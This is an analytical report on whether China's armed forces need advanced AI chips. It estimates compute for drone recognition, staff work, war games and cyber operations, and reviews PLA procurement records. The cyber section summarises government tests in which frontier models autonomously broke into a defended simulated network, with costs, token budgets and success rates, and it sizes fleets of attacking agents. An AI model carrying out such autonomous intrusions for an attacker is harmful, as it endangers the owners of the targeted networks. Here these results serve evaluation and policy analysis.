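AI models some months behind the frontier may be good enough for China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), depending on what they want AI to do. An analyst can sort military uses by whether they need chips mainly to train models or to run them, how many chips they need, and whether an older model would do the job nearly as well.

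The PLA does not publish its workloads, so the scales in the table come from examples with assumed workloads. Any of these scales could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Use | Training or inference | Rough scale in data centres | Needs a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition aboard drones and missiles | Training; the inference happens on board | A few H100e, or about 1,000 for short periods | No |
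| Satellite and sensor data | Inference | Tens of H100e with small models, thousands with large ones | Not for spotting objects |
| Staff work and targeting advice | Inference | Hundreds to tens of thousands of H100e | Not for staff work, perhaps for targeting |
| War games | Mostly inference | Thousands of H100e, with no natural upper limit | Helpful, not essential |
| Weapons physics | Neither | A large supercomputer | No |
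| Cyber operations | Inference, but only after a frontier training run | About 5 H100e per attacking agent | Yes, against well-defended targets |

### Recognition software and sensor data

A drone that recognises targets usually runs a small model on a chip it carries, because an enemy can jam its radio link. Counts of data-centre compute exclude those chips. Data centres are needed only to train the model, which takes little compute. Suppose the model needs 100 billion operations to process an image and three times as many to learn from it. Training on a million images, each shown 100 times, then takes 3×10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can do in a day at 35% utilisation. Training a thousand versions for different cameras, targets and weather would take 1,000 H100s a day. Good pictures of enemy equipment are probably harder to get than the compute.

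Searching satellite images takes more, but still not much:

1. At half a metre per pixel, the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land fill about 600 million images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.
2. A recognition model that does 400 billion operations per image needs 2.4×10^20 operations for all of them.
3. At 35% utilisation, 8 H100e can do that in a day.

Watching 10,000 live video feeds with the same model, at ten frames a second, would take another 115 or so.

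The PLA would need much more compute if it wanted a large model to interpret what the images show. A model with 100 billion active parameters that turns each satellite image into 1,000 tokens would use 500 times as much computation per image, so covering the world's land every day would take about 4,000 H100e.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes a similar distinction in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026): many computer-vision tasks do not need advanced chips, but combining data from many sensors, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions do. He is right about the kind of chip, but 4,000 H100e is equivalent to only about 5,200 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei had sold about 900,000 of those by March 2026.

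### Language models for staff work

Headquarters staff could use language models to summarise reports, translate intercepted messages, draft orders and plan supplies. Suppose 100,000 of them use 100,000 tokens a day each:

1. Together they use 10 billion tokens a day, or 417 million an hour.
2. At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, that takes about 520 H100e running constantly.
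3. At 55% utilisation, it takes about 950.

That is about 0.05% of the 1.82 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted in mainland China, and a smaller share of the late-2026 total. If everyone worked the same eight hours, the PLA would need about 1,560 H100e. If all of its roughly 2 million active personnel used models this heavily around the clock, it would need about 19,000, or about 1% of ChinaTalk's count.

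The example probably overstates ordinary use, because ChinaTalk's rate is low for many kinds of tokens and 100,000 tokens a day is a lot for one person. *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (Hale, 2026) reports about 200,000 tokens per employee a month for the US Army. At that level, 100,000 staff would keep only about 35 H100e busy. But AI agents could raise use far above the example, because one agent can use millions of tokens on a single task.

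Staff work does not need a frontier model. To get a model with knowledge of its work, the PLA can train an existing Chinese model further on military documents instead of training one from scratch. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 3×10^21 FLOP, or 100 H100e for one day.

Targeting advice is harder to classify. Bresnick suggests the PLA may want decision-support software partly to make up for a weak and inexperienced officer corps. But inexperienced officers are also less likely to notice a bad recommendation, so model quality may matter more to the PLA than to an army with better officers.

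### War games and weapons physics

Traditional war-game software moves units by fixed rules and runs on ordinary processors. Language models can now play the commanders, which makes the games more flexible but takes much more compute. If 50 simulated commanders each make 100 decisions and use 2,000 tokens per decision, one game takes 10 million tokens, or 12.5 H100e-hours. Planners need many games, because a single result may be due to chance. Running 10,000 games in 12 hours would take about 10,400 H100e.

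War games can use almost any amount of compute, since planners can always add more units or try more plans. But each extra game adds less benefit, and 10,000 games based on wrong assumptions about the enemy could all be wrong in the same way.

Weapons physics covers simulations of explosions, nuclear warheads and the airflow around missiles. Rounding errors can build up over the many small steps in these calculations, so engineers usually use 64-bit numbers. AI chips get most of their speed from 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so H100e is the wrong unit for measuring this work.

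An analyst who judged China's capacity for weapons physics by the H100e total of its Nvidia H20s would badly overestimate it. China's 1.5 million H20s add up to about 224,000 H100e, five times as much as the American supercomputer El Capitan. But each H20 does only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so together they have a peak 64-bit speed of about 1.5 EFLOPS, less than the 1.74 EFLOPS that El Capitan achieved in the Top500 test.

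China has supercomputers suited to this work. Its Sunway TaihuLight, built with Chinese-designed processors, became the fastest machine on the Top500 list in 2016. AI chips are also good at training neural networks to imitate slow simulations, but researchers must first run enough of those simulations to provide the training data.

### Huang's claim about China's military

In July 2025, the CNN presenter Fareed Zakaria asked Jensen Huang whether American chips might "supercharge" Chinese weapons. Huang claimed that China's military does not need Nvidia's chips. According to the transcript of CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2025), he said the military would avoid American technology because Washington could restrict access at any time, and that China already had plenty of computing capacity, including many supercomputers built by its own engineers.

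The first reason is a prediction about what the PLA will buy, and Chinese procurement records cast doubt on it. It also overstates how much chips depend on continued American support. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech* points out that owners of smuggled chips may have trouble getting software updates, but that Washington would probably find it hard to disable the chips remotely. China could also keep them disconnected from the internet. An army that already has the chips can keep using them after a ban, although it may struggle to replace them.

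The second reason is much stronger. The satellite search with a large model, the video feeds, the staff work, the overnight war games and 1,000 cyber agents (worked out below) need about 21,000 H100e in total, less than 1% of the 2.5 to 2.9 million in mainland China. Chinese-made chips could do all of this work. The supercomputers that Huang mentioned are the right machines for weapons physics.

Rakesh Kumar, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Illinois, supports Huang's side. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (Kumar, 2025), he argues that network security, facial recognition, logistics and robotics can use much simpler models than the best ones, and that China can make the chips for them. He adds that China will accept higher costs for military technology. That is plausible because the amounts are small. At $20,000 per 910C, 21,000 H100e would cost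 about $550 million.

But Huang's conclusion also depends on his view, given in the same CNN interview, that "in the final analysis" he did not think it mattered who got there first in AI. If a military advantage comes from having the best model, it does matter, and spare chips for running older models are not enough. Bresnick notes that American chips can help the PLA even if it never buys one, because Chinese developers use them to train models that the military then adopts. Whether China has enough compute for military use would then depend on whether those developers can do frontier training.

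### Testing the claim on cyber operations

Breaking into computer networks is a good test of Huang's claim because an attempt can take little compute and still depend heavily on the quality of the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

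The successful attacks cost very little to run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Real attacks would probably be harder, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But even an attack that cost 100 times as much would come to $16,800, which is trivial for a state.

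The number of chips needed is also small. AISI reported that in an earlier test, in April, the leading models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At ChinaTalk's rate, 100 million tokens take 125 H100e-hours, so a site with 1,000 H100e could make about 190 attempts of that size a day.

Not every country with 1,000 H100e can mount such attacks, because they also require a trained model, and the price of a run does not include training. OpenAI used an estimated 9.4×10^26 FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra. If a model has 100 billion active parameters, a 100-million-token attempt takes about 2×10^19 FLOP, so Astra's training used as much compute as roughly 47 million such attempts.

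#### Can more attempts make up for a weaker model?

An attacker with a weaker model might compensate by making more attempts, but whether that works depends on why the model fails. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
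| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These success rates come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. If the older model fails at medium challenges only through bad luck, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 39% of the time, more often than a single attempt by the newer model. If it fails because it lacks a necessary skill, more attempts will not help. That looks more like what happened on Zero Energy, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

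So an older model and plenty of chips may be enough against many weakly defended targets, but not against the best-defended ones, which an armed force would often care about most. Kumar wrote in December 2025 that there were signs the benefits of the best models were levelling off, but results since then suggest that this is not happening in hacking.

#### What a delay of a few months costs

Chinese models trail the American frontier by some months. In 2025, AISI found that freely downloadable models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were 6 to 10 months behind in cyber skills. The gap later narrowed, but AISI warned that such models might still not match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

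A delay of that length hardly matters for staff work, but in cyber operations it gives the leading country time to attack first and to fix its own systems. American defenders may have used a better model to find and fix a particular flaw by the time a Chinese model can find it. The advantage is only partial, because many organisations install patches late or not at all.

Huang's claim therefore holds for most of the uses in the table but fails for cyber operations against strong defences, unless Chinese developers reach the frontier themselves. China could also steal a finished American model. It would then need no training run, and it has ample chips to run the model.

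### When the national total would matter

Most of the military uses in the examples fit into a tiny part of China's compute because the examples assume a modest amount of work. Large fleets of agents would take up a larger part. If an attacking agent processes 100 million tokens a day, it uses about 5.2 H100e.

| Agents working continuously | H100e needed | Share of mainland China's compute | Share of American-owned compute |
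|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,200 | 0.2% | about 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 520,000 | 18% to 21% | about 1.4% |
| 1 million | 5.2 million | about twice the total | about 14% |

Dwarkesh Patel has pointed out that a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Both countries could easily run a thousand, but by this calculation only the United States could run a million. The result depends heavily on the token rate, however. At the 12.5 million tokens per hour implied by ChinaTalk's figure for casual users, a million agents would need about 330,000 H100e, which China could supply.

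Growth could have a similar effect. ChinaTalk estimates that the world's token use is growing about fivefold a year. If the PLA's needs started at 21,000 H100e and grew that fast for two years, they would reach 525,000 H100e, or about 7% of the 7.3 million projected for mainland China at the end of 2028.

#### Wartime demand

War would raise China's demand for compute while reducing its supply. Headquarters would use models around the clock, drones would send back much more video, and cyber units would both attack and defend. China would probably lose the million or so H100e that its companies use abroad, along with most smuggled chips and imported parts. The enemy might also attack power stations, cables or data centres.

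The scattered layout of China's data centres makes it hard to train large models, but it could be an advantage in a war. A small site can go on running models alone, so an enemy would have to hit many sites to destroy most of China's capacity for inference, while a large training cluster is a much better target.

#### Requisitioning civilian data centres

China's 2010 National Defence Mobilisation Law allows the state to requisition civilian property and facilities for defence. A tenth of the mainland's compute would give the PLA 250,000 to 290,000 H100e, about 12 to 14 times the 21,000 in the examples. The PLA could therefore meet its ordinary needs by taking over a few sites, without requisitioning anything from most companies.

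Requisitioning data centres works much better for inference than for training. The state could copy a finished model to many separate data centres, but taking legal control of scattered chips would not turn them into a training cluster.

Before using civilian data centres for secret work, the PLA would also have to remove other customers' data, vet the staff, cut unnecessary connections and link the sites to military networks. This could take weeks at unprepared sites. Beijing's planned national network of mostly state-run data centres could make it quicker.

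Requisitioning idle chips would do little economic harm, but by 2026 China was short of AI capacity. Requisition would then displace work for factories, banks and transport companies, some of which the war effort would also need. An analyst should therefore compare military demand with the chips the state could spare, not with China's total.

### How the US military gets its compute

American forces use government machines for some work and commercial suppliers for much of the rest. The El Capitan supercomputer belongs to the Department of Energy, which uses it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. The Pentagon also runs supercomputers for military research. In 2022 it awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, covering secret and unclassified work.

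The Pentagon relies on commercial developers for language models. Its GenAI.mil platform first offered Google's Gemini, then added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). It is open to about 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). More than 2 million people used it in one week of September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), but only about half a million were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

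If each of the 2 million weekly users needed 100,000 tokens a day, serving them would take about 19,000 H100e at 55% utilisation. That is about 0.05% of the 37 million H100e that American companies owned in October 2026.

The US Army nevertheless ran out of tokens. It offered staff unlimited use in May 2026, but they had used up the supply by mid-June and the Army restored limits, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*. The Army buys tokens as a commercial service, and U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* explains that its information office had bought a limited number, after which units could buy their own. Staff had used up a prepaid allowance while American companies still had tens of millions of H100e, so the shortage does not show that armies need enormous amounts of compute.

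Buying from commercial developers lets the US military use new models without paying for its own training runs, but its access then depends on contracts, budgets and security approval. The Army planned to extend its service to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information, because staff cannot put secret documents into an ordinary online chatbot.

The Defense Production Act also lets the US president require private companies to put defence orders ahead of others. In a pollution lawsuit over AI data centres in Mississippi, the Justice Department argued that the sites were needed for national security (Terrill, 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*). The government therefore already treats some commercial data centres as part of the country's defence.

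Both governments could draw on civilian compute in a war, but the Pentagon's suppliers develop the frontier models and own or rent far more chips than the PLA's. The PLA's domestic suppliers could give it plenty of capacity to run good models, though usually not the best ones. PLA units could also run short of tokens, as the US Army did, if their budgets or secrecy rules kept them from using the chips China has.

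## Reading the evidence of what the Chinese military buys and rents

The PLA does not publish how many AI chips it has, but it advertises many of its smaller purchases so that companies can bid for them. Researchers and journalists have collected thousands of these procurement records. The records are good evidence of which chips and models the PLA wants, but much weaker evidence of how much compute it has.

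### What a procurement record shows

One purchase can leave several records, and an analyst who treats each record as a separate purchase will count it more than once. A unit may announce that it intends to buy something, ask for bids, and then publish an award notice with the winning company and the price. The first two records show only what the unit wanted, while the award notice shows that a supplier agreed to deliver it, but not that the goods arrived.

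*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These ranged from face-recognition cameras to tools for detecting ships and submarines. Most had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The collection contains no classified documents and no requests for major weapons systems. The requests are no longer online, so outsiders can't easily check them.

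Award notices give a better idea of the money involved. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. The 2,090 with a stated value totalled $535.5 million. If the PLA had spent all of that on H100s at $25,000 each, it would have bought about 21,000, less than 1% of the compute now in mainland China. The true number must be far smaller, because the contracts also paid for drones, robots and software.

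McFaul and colleagues note that a supplier that does well on a public contract may later win others by invitation, without open bidding. The records could therefore include a small trial but omit the large order that followed it.

### Six years of requests for Nvidia chips

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) is the largest study of the PLA's demand for American chips. Costello wrote it for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a particular AI chip, and WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the numbers for four Nvidia models.

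| Chip | Records | When sales to China needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | from October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | from October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | from October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | from October 2023 |

The table counts records, and one record can cover a single workstation or a whole cluster. Some of the 322 records date from before the restrictions, so not all of them are cases of evasion.

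The buyers came from nearly every branch of the PLA and included units that simulate nuclear explosions, plan war games and carry out cyberattacks, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing asked for four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by rapidly guessing them. Hashcat does not need an AI model, so the military does not always order AI chips to run AI.

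Export controls slowed the PLA down. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which does research for the PLA's Cyberspace Force, had to readvertise some contracts after its first attempts failed. Costello estimates that the military took about a year to adapt, partly by using new suppliers and partly by asking for less.

The records show what suppliers promised, not what they delivered, so Costello overstated the case in telling The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. It would still be surprising if none of the chips had arrived. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* reports that several blacklisted institutions say on their own websites that they use older Nvidia chips.

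### CSET's examples

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware in thousands of PLA records from the previous three years. They say the records do not allow them to assess the scale of the hardware's use.

One PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s in May 2025. It wanted to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba model with 32 billion to study how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. At two bytes per parameter, the two models take up 204 gigabytes, which fits on three H100s. The other 13 chips would leave room for further training or for many users at once.

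In July 2024, another unit sought 10 million "core hours" on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia A100s or older V100s. A core hour normally means the use of one core of an ordinary processor for an hour, and a server may have a hundred cores or more. Ten million core hours is about 1,140 cores running for a year, which roughly ten such servers could provide. An analyst who mistook cores for AI chips would wrongly report a cluster of about 1,140 A100s.

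### The Northwestern Polytechnical University case

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the defence industry. In 2001 the United States put it on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, and normally refuses licences to sell the university controlled technology.

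Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 for the Reuters article *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Six contracts belonged to the university.

| Contract | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase by the management school, October | 2 H200s | 2 |
| Two rentals by the cybersecurity school, January | 16 H200s | 16 |
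| Other rentals | 8 A100s and 8 A800s | 5 |
| Rental for engineering simulations, April | at least 24 A100s | 7.5 |
| Total | at least 58 | about 31 |

The total is about 0.001% of the 2.5 to 2.9 million H100e in mainland China. The rented chips may be outside the mainland, since the records contain little information about where the servers were.

The management school's two chips cost 874,700 yuan ($123,000), or about $61,500 each. This is more than twice the $25,000 to $30,000 assumed earlier for licensed H200s. The seller was a little-known local company, and restricted chips can be expected to have a high price when they pass through resellers.

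The rentals were much better value. Each covered a server with eight H200s for seven months, for fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular purpose) and reinforcement learning. The larger contract cost 441,700 yuan:

1. Eight chips running for seven months provide about 41,000 chip-hours, so each hour cost 10.8 yuan, or about $1.50.
2. Renting one chip for the whole period cost about 55,000 yuan, an eighth of what the management school paid to buy one.
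3. At 35% utilisation, the server could do about 5×10^22 FLOP in that time.

That is 1/18,000 of the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, but about 17 times the compute needed to train a model with 50 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens of military text. Memory is the tighter limit, because the eight chips have about 1,130 gigabytes and common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter. The server could therefore fully retrain a model with up to about 70 billion parameters in total. For larger models, the school would have to use methods that adjust only a small part of the model.

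Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics reached a similar conclusion, telling Bloomberg that one such server is the right size for a research laboratory but is enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for cyber operations or autonomous weapons.

#### Where the chips came from and who used them

Hardly any licensed H200s had reached China when the cybersecurity school awarded its contracts in January, so the chips it rented were probably either smuggled or in a foreign data centre. By October some licensed H200s were in the country, so the management school's two could have been diverted from a legal shipment, although the licences exclude buyers like this university.

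The chips in the October notice were probably delivered because, according to Baptista, Chinese public buyers must check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. But the notice does not confirm that the chips arrived, as EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) points out. Suppliers also sometimes lie, and in February 2026 the PLA's procurement platform announced a one-year ban on a major supplier, Shanxi 100 Trust, for falsifying its bidding documents.

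The cybersecurity school's rentals are better evidence of military use than the management school's purchase of two H200s. According to Bloomberg, the cybersecurity school says that it carries out important national cyber tasks and that many of its graduates join military units. A management school could want the chips for ordinary research. Even at the Seven Sons, most graduates do not go into the defence industry. At the six for which The Wire China gives figures, 13% to 26% of employed graduates worked for defence contractors in 2019.

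The other universities in Baptista's review also bought very few chips. Shenzhen University bought three H100s, and Wuhan University of Technology bought one H100 and four A100s. Several of the institutions had close links to military research, but a Chinese university that buys Nvidia chips is not necessarily part of the PLA.

### The Jinan supercomputing centre

Another blacklisted buyer is the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, a civilian institution on the Entity List since 2021. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found that in June 2026 the center awarded a 148,500 yuan ($22,000) contract for "one batch" of Nvidia's RTX 5090 and DGX Spark. The RTX 5090 is a gaming graphics card that can also run AI models, and the DGX Spark is a small desktop AI computer.

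The notice does not state how many of each the centre bought. It also does not specify whether the cards were the standard RTX 5090, which needs an export licence for China, or a version Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia's Chinese website lists the DGX Spark for sale, but that does not make it legal to sell one to a blacklisted centre.

The whole sum would buy 11 RTX 5090s at the American list price of $1,999 each. Each card is worth at most 0.4 H100e, so the total would be less than 5 H100e. The case shows a blacklisted centre getting Nvidia products through a domestic supplier, but it provides almost no information about China's military compute.

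### Setting the records beside the national total

In the largest single contract that WireScreen documents, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) ordered a computing cluster of 474 nodes, or servers, for 396 million yuan (about $55 million). NUDT has been on the Entity List since 2015. WireScreen's announcement does not state which chips the cluster contains. If every node held eight A100s, the cluster would have about 1,200 H100e. Eight H100s per node would cost about $95 million at $25,000 each, so the budget would cover at most about 2,200 H100e. The figure would be far lower if the nodes contain mostly ordinary processors.

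WireScreen also describes an agreement worth 20 million yuan under which the PLA's logistics force can rent chips by the hour from Paratera, a Chinese computing company. At the price Northwestern Polytechnical paid, that would rent about 210 H200s for a year.

| Record | H100e |
|---|---|
| NUDT cluster | up to 1,200 with A100s, or 2,200 at the budget limit |
| Paratera agreement | about 210 for a year |
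| Northwestern Polytechnical's six contracts | about 31 |
| PLA laboratory's request for H100s | 16 |
| Beijing cyber unit's request, assuming eight A100s per server | 10 |
| Jinan centre's "one batch" | less than 5 |

Even at the budget limit, all of these come to about 2,500 H100e, or 0.1% of the compute in mainland China.

Adding the other records requires guesswork. If each of the 322 records that name one of the four Nvidia models represented one eight-chip server, together they would come to about 1,200 H100e. Four servers each would bring that to about 4,900, still only about 0.2% of the mainland total. Repeated and failed tenders would make these estimates too high, and large clusters would make them too low.

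### Chinese chips in PLA systems

Nvidia attributes the small numbers to China's supply of domestic chips. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that China has enough of them for all its military uses, "with millions to spare". China had acquired about 2.45 million Chinese-made AI chips by the end of 2025, by ChinaTalk's count, but they were not spare, since the country was short of AI capacity in 2026.

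The PLA buys Chinese chips. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found that 100 Trust had won defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan for AI hardware. The company builds its systems mainly on Huawei's Ascend AI chips and Kunpeng processors. A 30 million yuan contract would buy about 210 Ascend 910Cs at $20,000 each, or roughly 165 H100e. That is more than five times the compute in Northwestern Polytechnical's contracts combined.

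Cheung also said that the PLA increased its use in 2025 of contractors that claim to use only domestic hardware. Reuters (2025) found that PLA affiliates sought and used Huawei chips, but could not verify all the tenders Cheung had seen.

The word "domestic" in a tender is not reliable evidence of a Chinese chip. WireScreen found that military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from the Chinese makers Sugon or Inspur, so that the purchase would look domestic. Live in the Future's *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips. The Specs Only Match Nvidia's H200* describes tenders from late 2025 in which Chinese universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, which are exactly the H200's specifications. An analyst should therefore identify the chip by comparing the tender's technical requirements with the specifications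 of known chips.

### DeepSeek and other open models

The records are clearer about models. Cheung and Lau found that the PLA sought tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of documents within six months. McFaul and Bresnick also found requests for models made by Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

One unit wanted DeepSeek to translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Another wanted it to help command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent penetration", or AI-assisted break-ins. Other requests involved propaganda and psychological warfare.

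These requests support Bresnick's point that the PLA benefits from American chips it never buys, since DeepSeek trained its best-known models on Nvidia hardware. Slowing China's commercial developers would probably delay new military capabilities, but the PLA can keep using any model it has already downloaded.

PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some praise it for running on less advanced chips, including Huawei's. Others, at an army academy, warn that its R1 model is too big for small drones and that V3 sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Both models have 671 billion parameters, although the academy researchers describe V3 as more compact. At one byte per parameter, each model needs about 670 gigabytes of memory, so only much smaller versions could run aboard a drone.

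### Are the needs small, or are large purchases hidden?

In response to the procurement studies, Nvidia spokesperson Rizzo told The Wire China for *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* that the PLA would not rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more. That is the scale of frontier training, but a unit that adapts an existing model may need only one server, so the few dozen chips at Northwestern Polytechnical could be useful to the military. "A few dozen" also understates the PLA's total if the NUDT cluster contains Nvidia chips.

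Most of the visible purchases look like those of laboratories with small needs. Their budgets and deadlines suit experiments, and Bloomberg found no sign that military-linked universities wanted large numbers of chips. If the PLA were building large Nvidia clusters through public tenders, researchers with thousands of records should have found bigger contracts than NUDT's.

Military buyers of restricted chips and their suppliers have good reason to hide the trade, and there is good evidence that some do. C4ADS found that the 56 restricted chips in its sample, worth $1.7 million, often passed through resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. One PLA signals intelligence unit in Nanjing included four Nvidia workstations in a building contract worth 2.56 million yuan. Some official records omit the buyer's name, which The Wire China takes as a sign that the buyer is a sensitive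 state body. These methods can hide who is buying and what they buy, but the known examples are small, so they are not evidence of a large secret stock of chips.

Physical size sets a loose limit on what the PLA could hide. At the Horinger campus's rate of power use per H100e, a Huawei site, 10,000 H100e would need about 21 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply without attracting attention. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would need about 210 megawatts, more than Horinger is estimated to use now. Satellite images would probably reveal a site that large, but not whether the PLA was using it.

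The small number of Nvidia chips is thus compatible with a much larger total of military compute. The PLA could use Chinese chips for its biggest systems, buy them under classified contracts, or run its work on machines that belong to state-owned defence companies. Studies that search for the names of Nvidia chips would miss nearly all of this. The 21,000 H100e estimated earlier for a range of military tasks could easily be part of the compute they miss.

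Suppliers' accounts may be a better place to look for large purchases than more PLA tenders. Digital China, which won the NUDT contract, is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange and has to report its revenue. In a securities filing, The Wire China found a 1.1 billion yuan equipment deal between another Nvidia partner and a state-owned finance company. A military contract of that size could pay for several thousand H100e, more than all the purchases in the table above.
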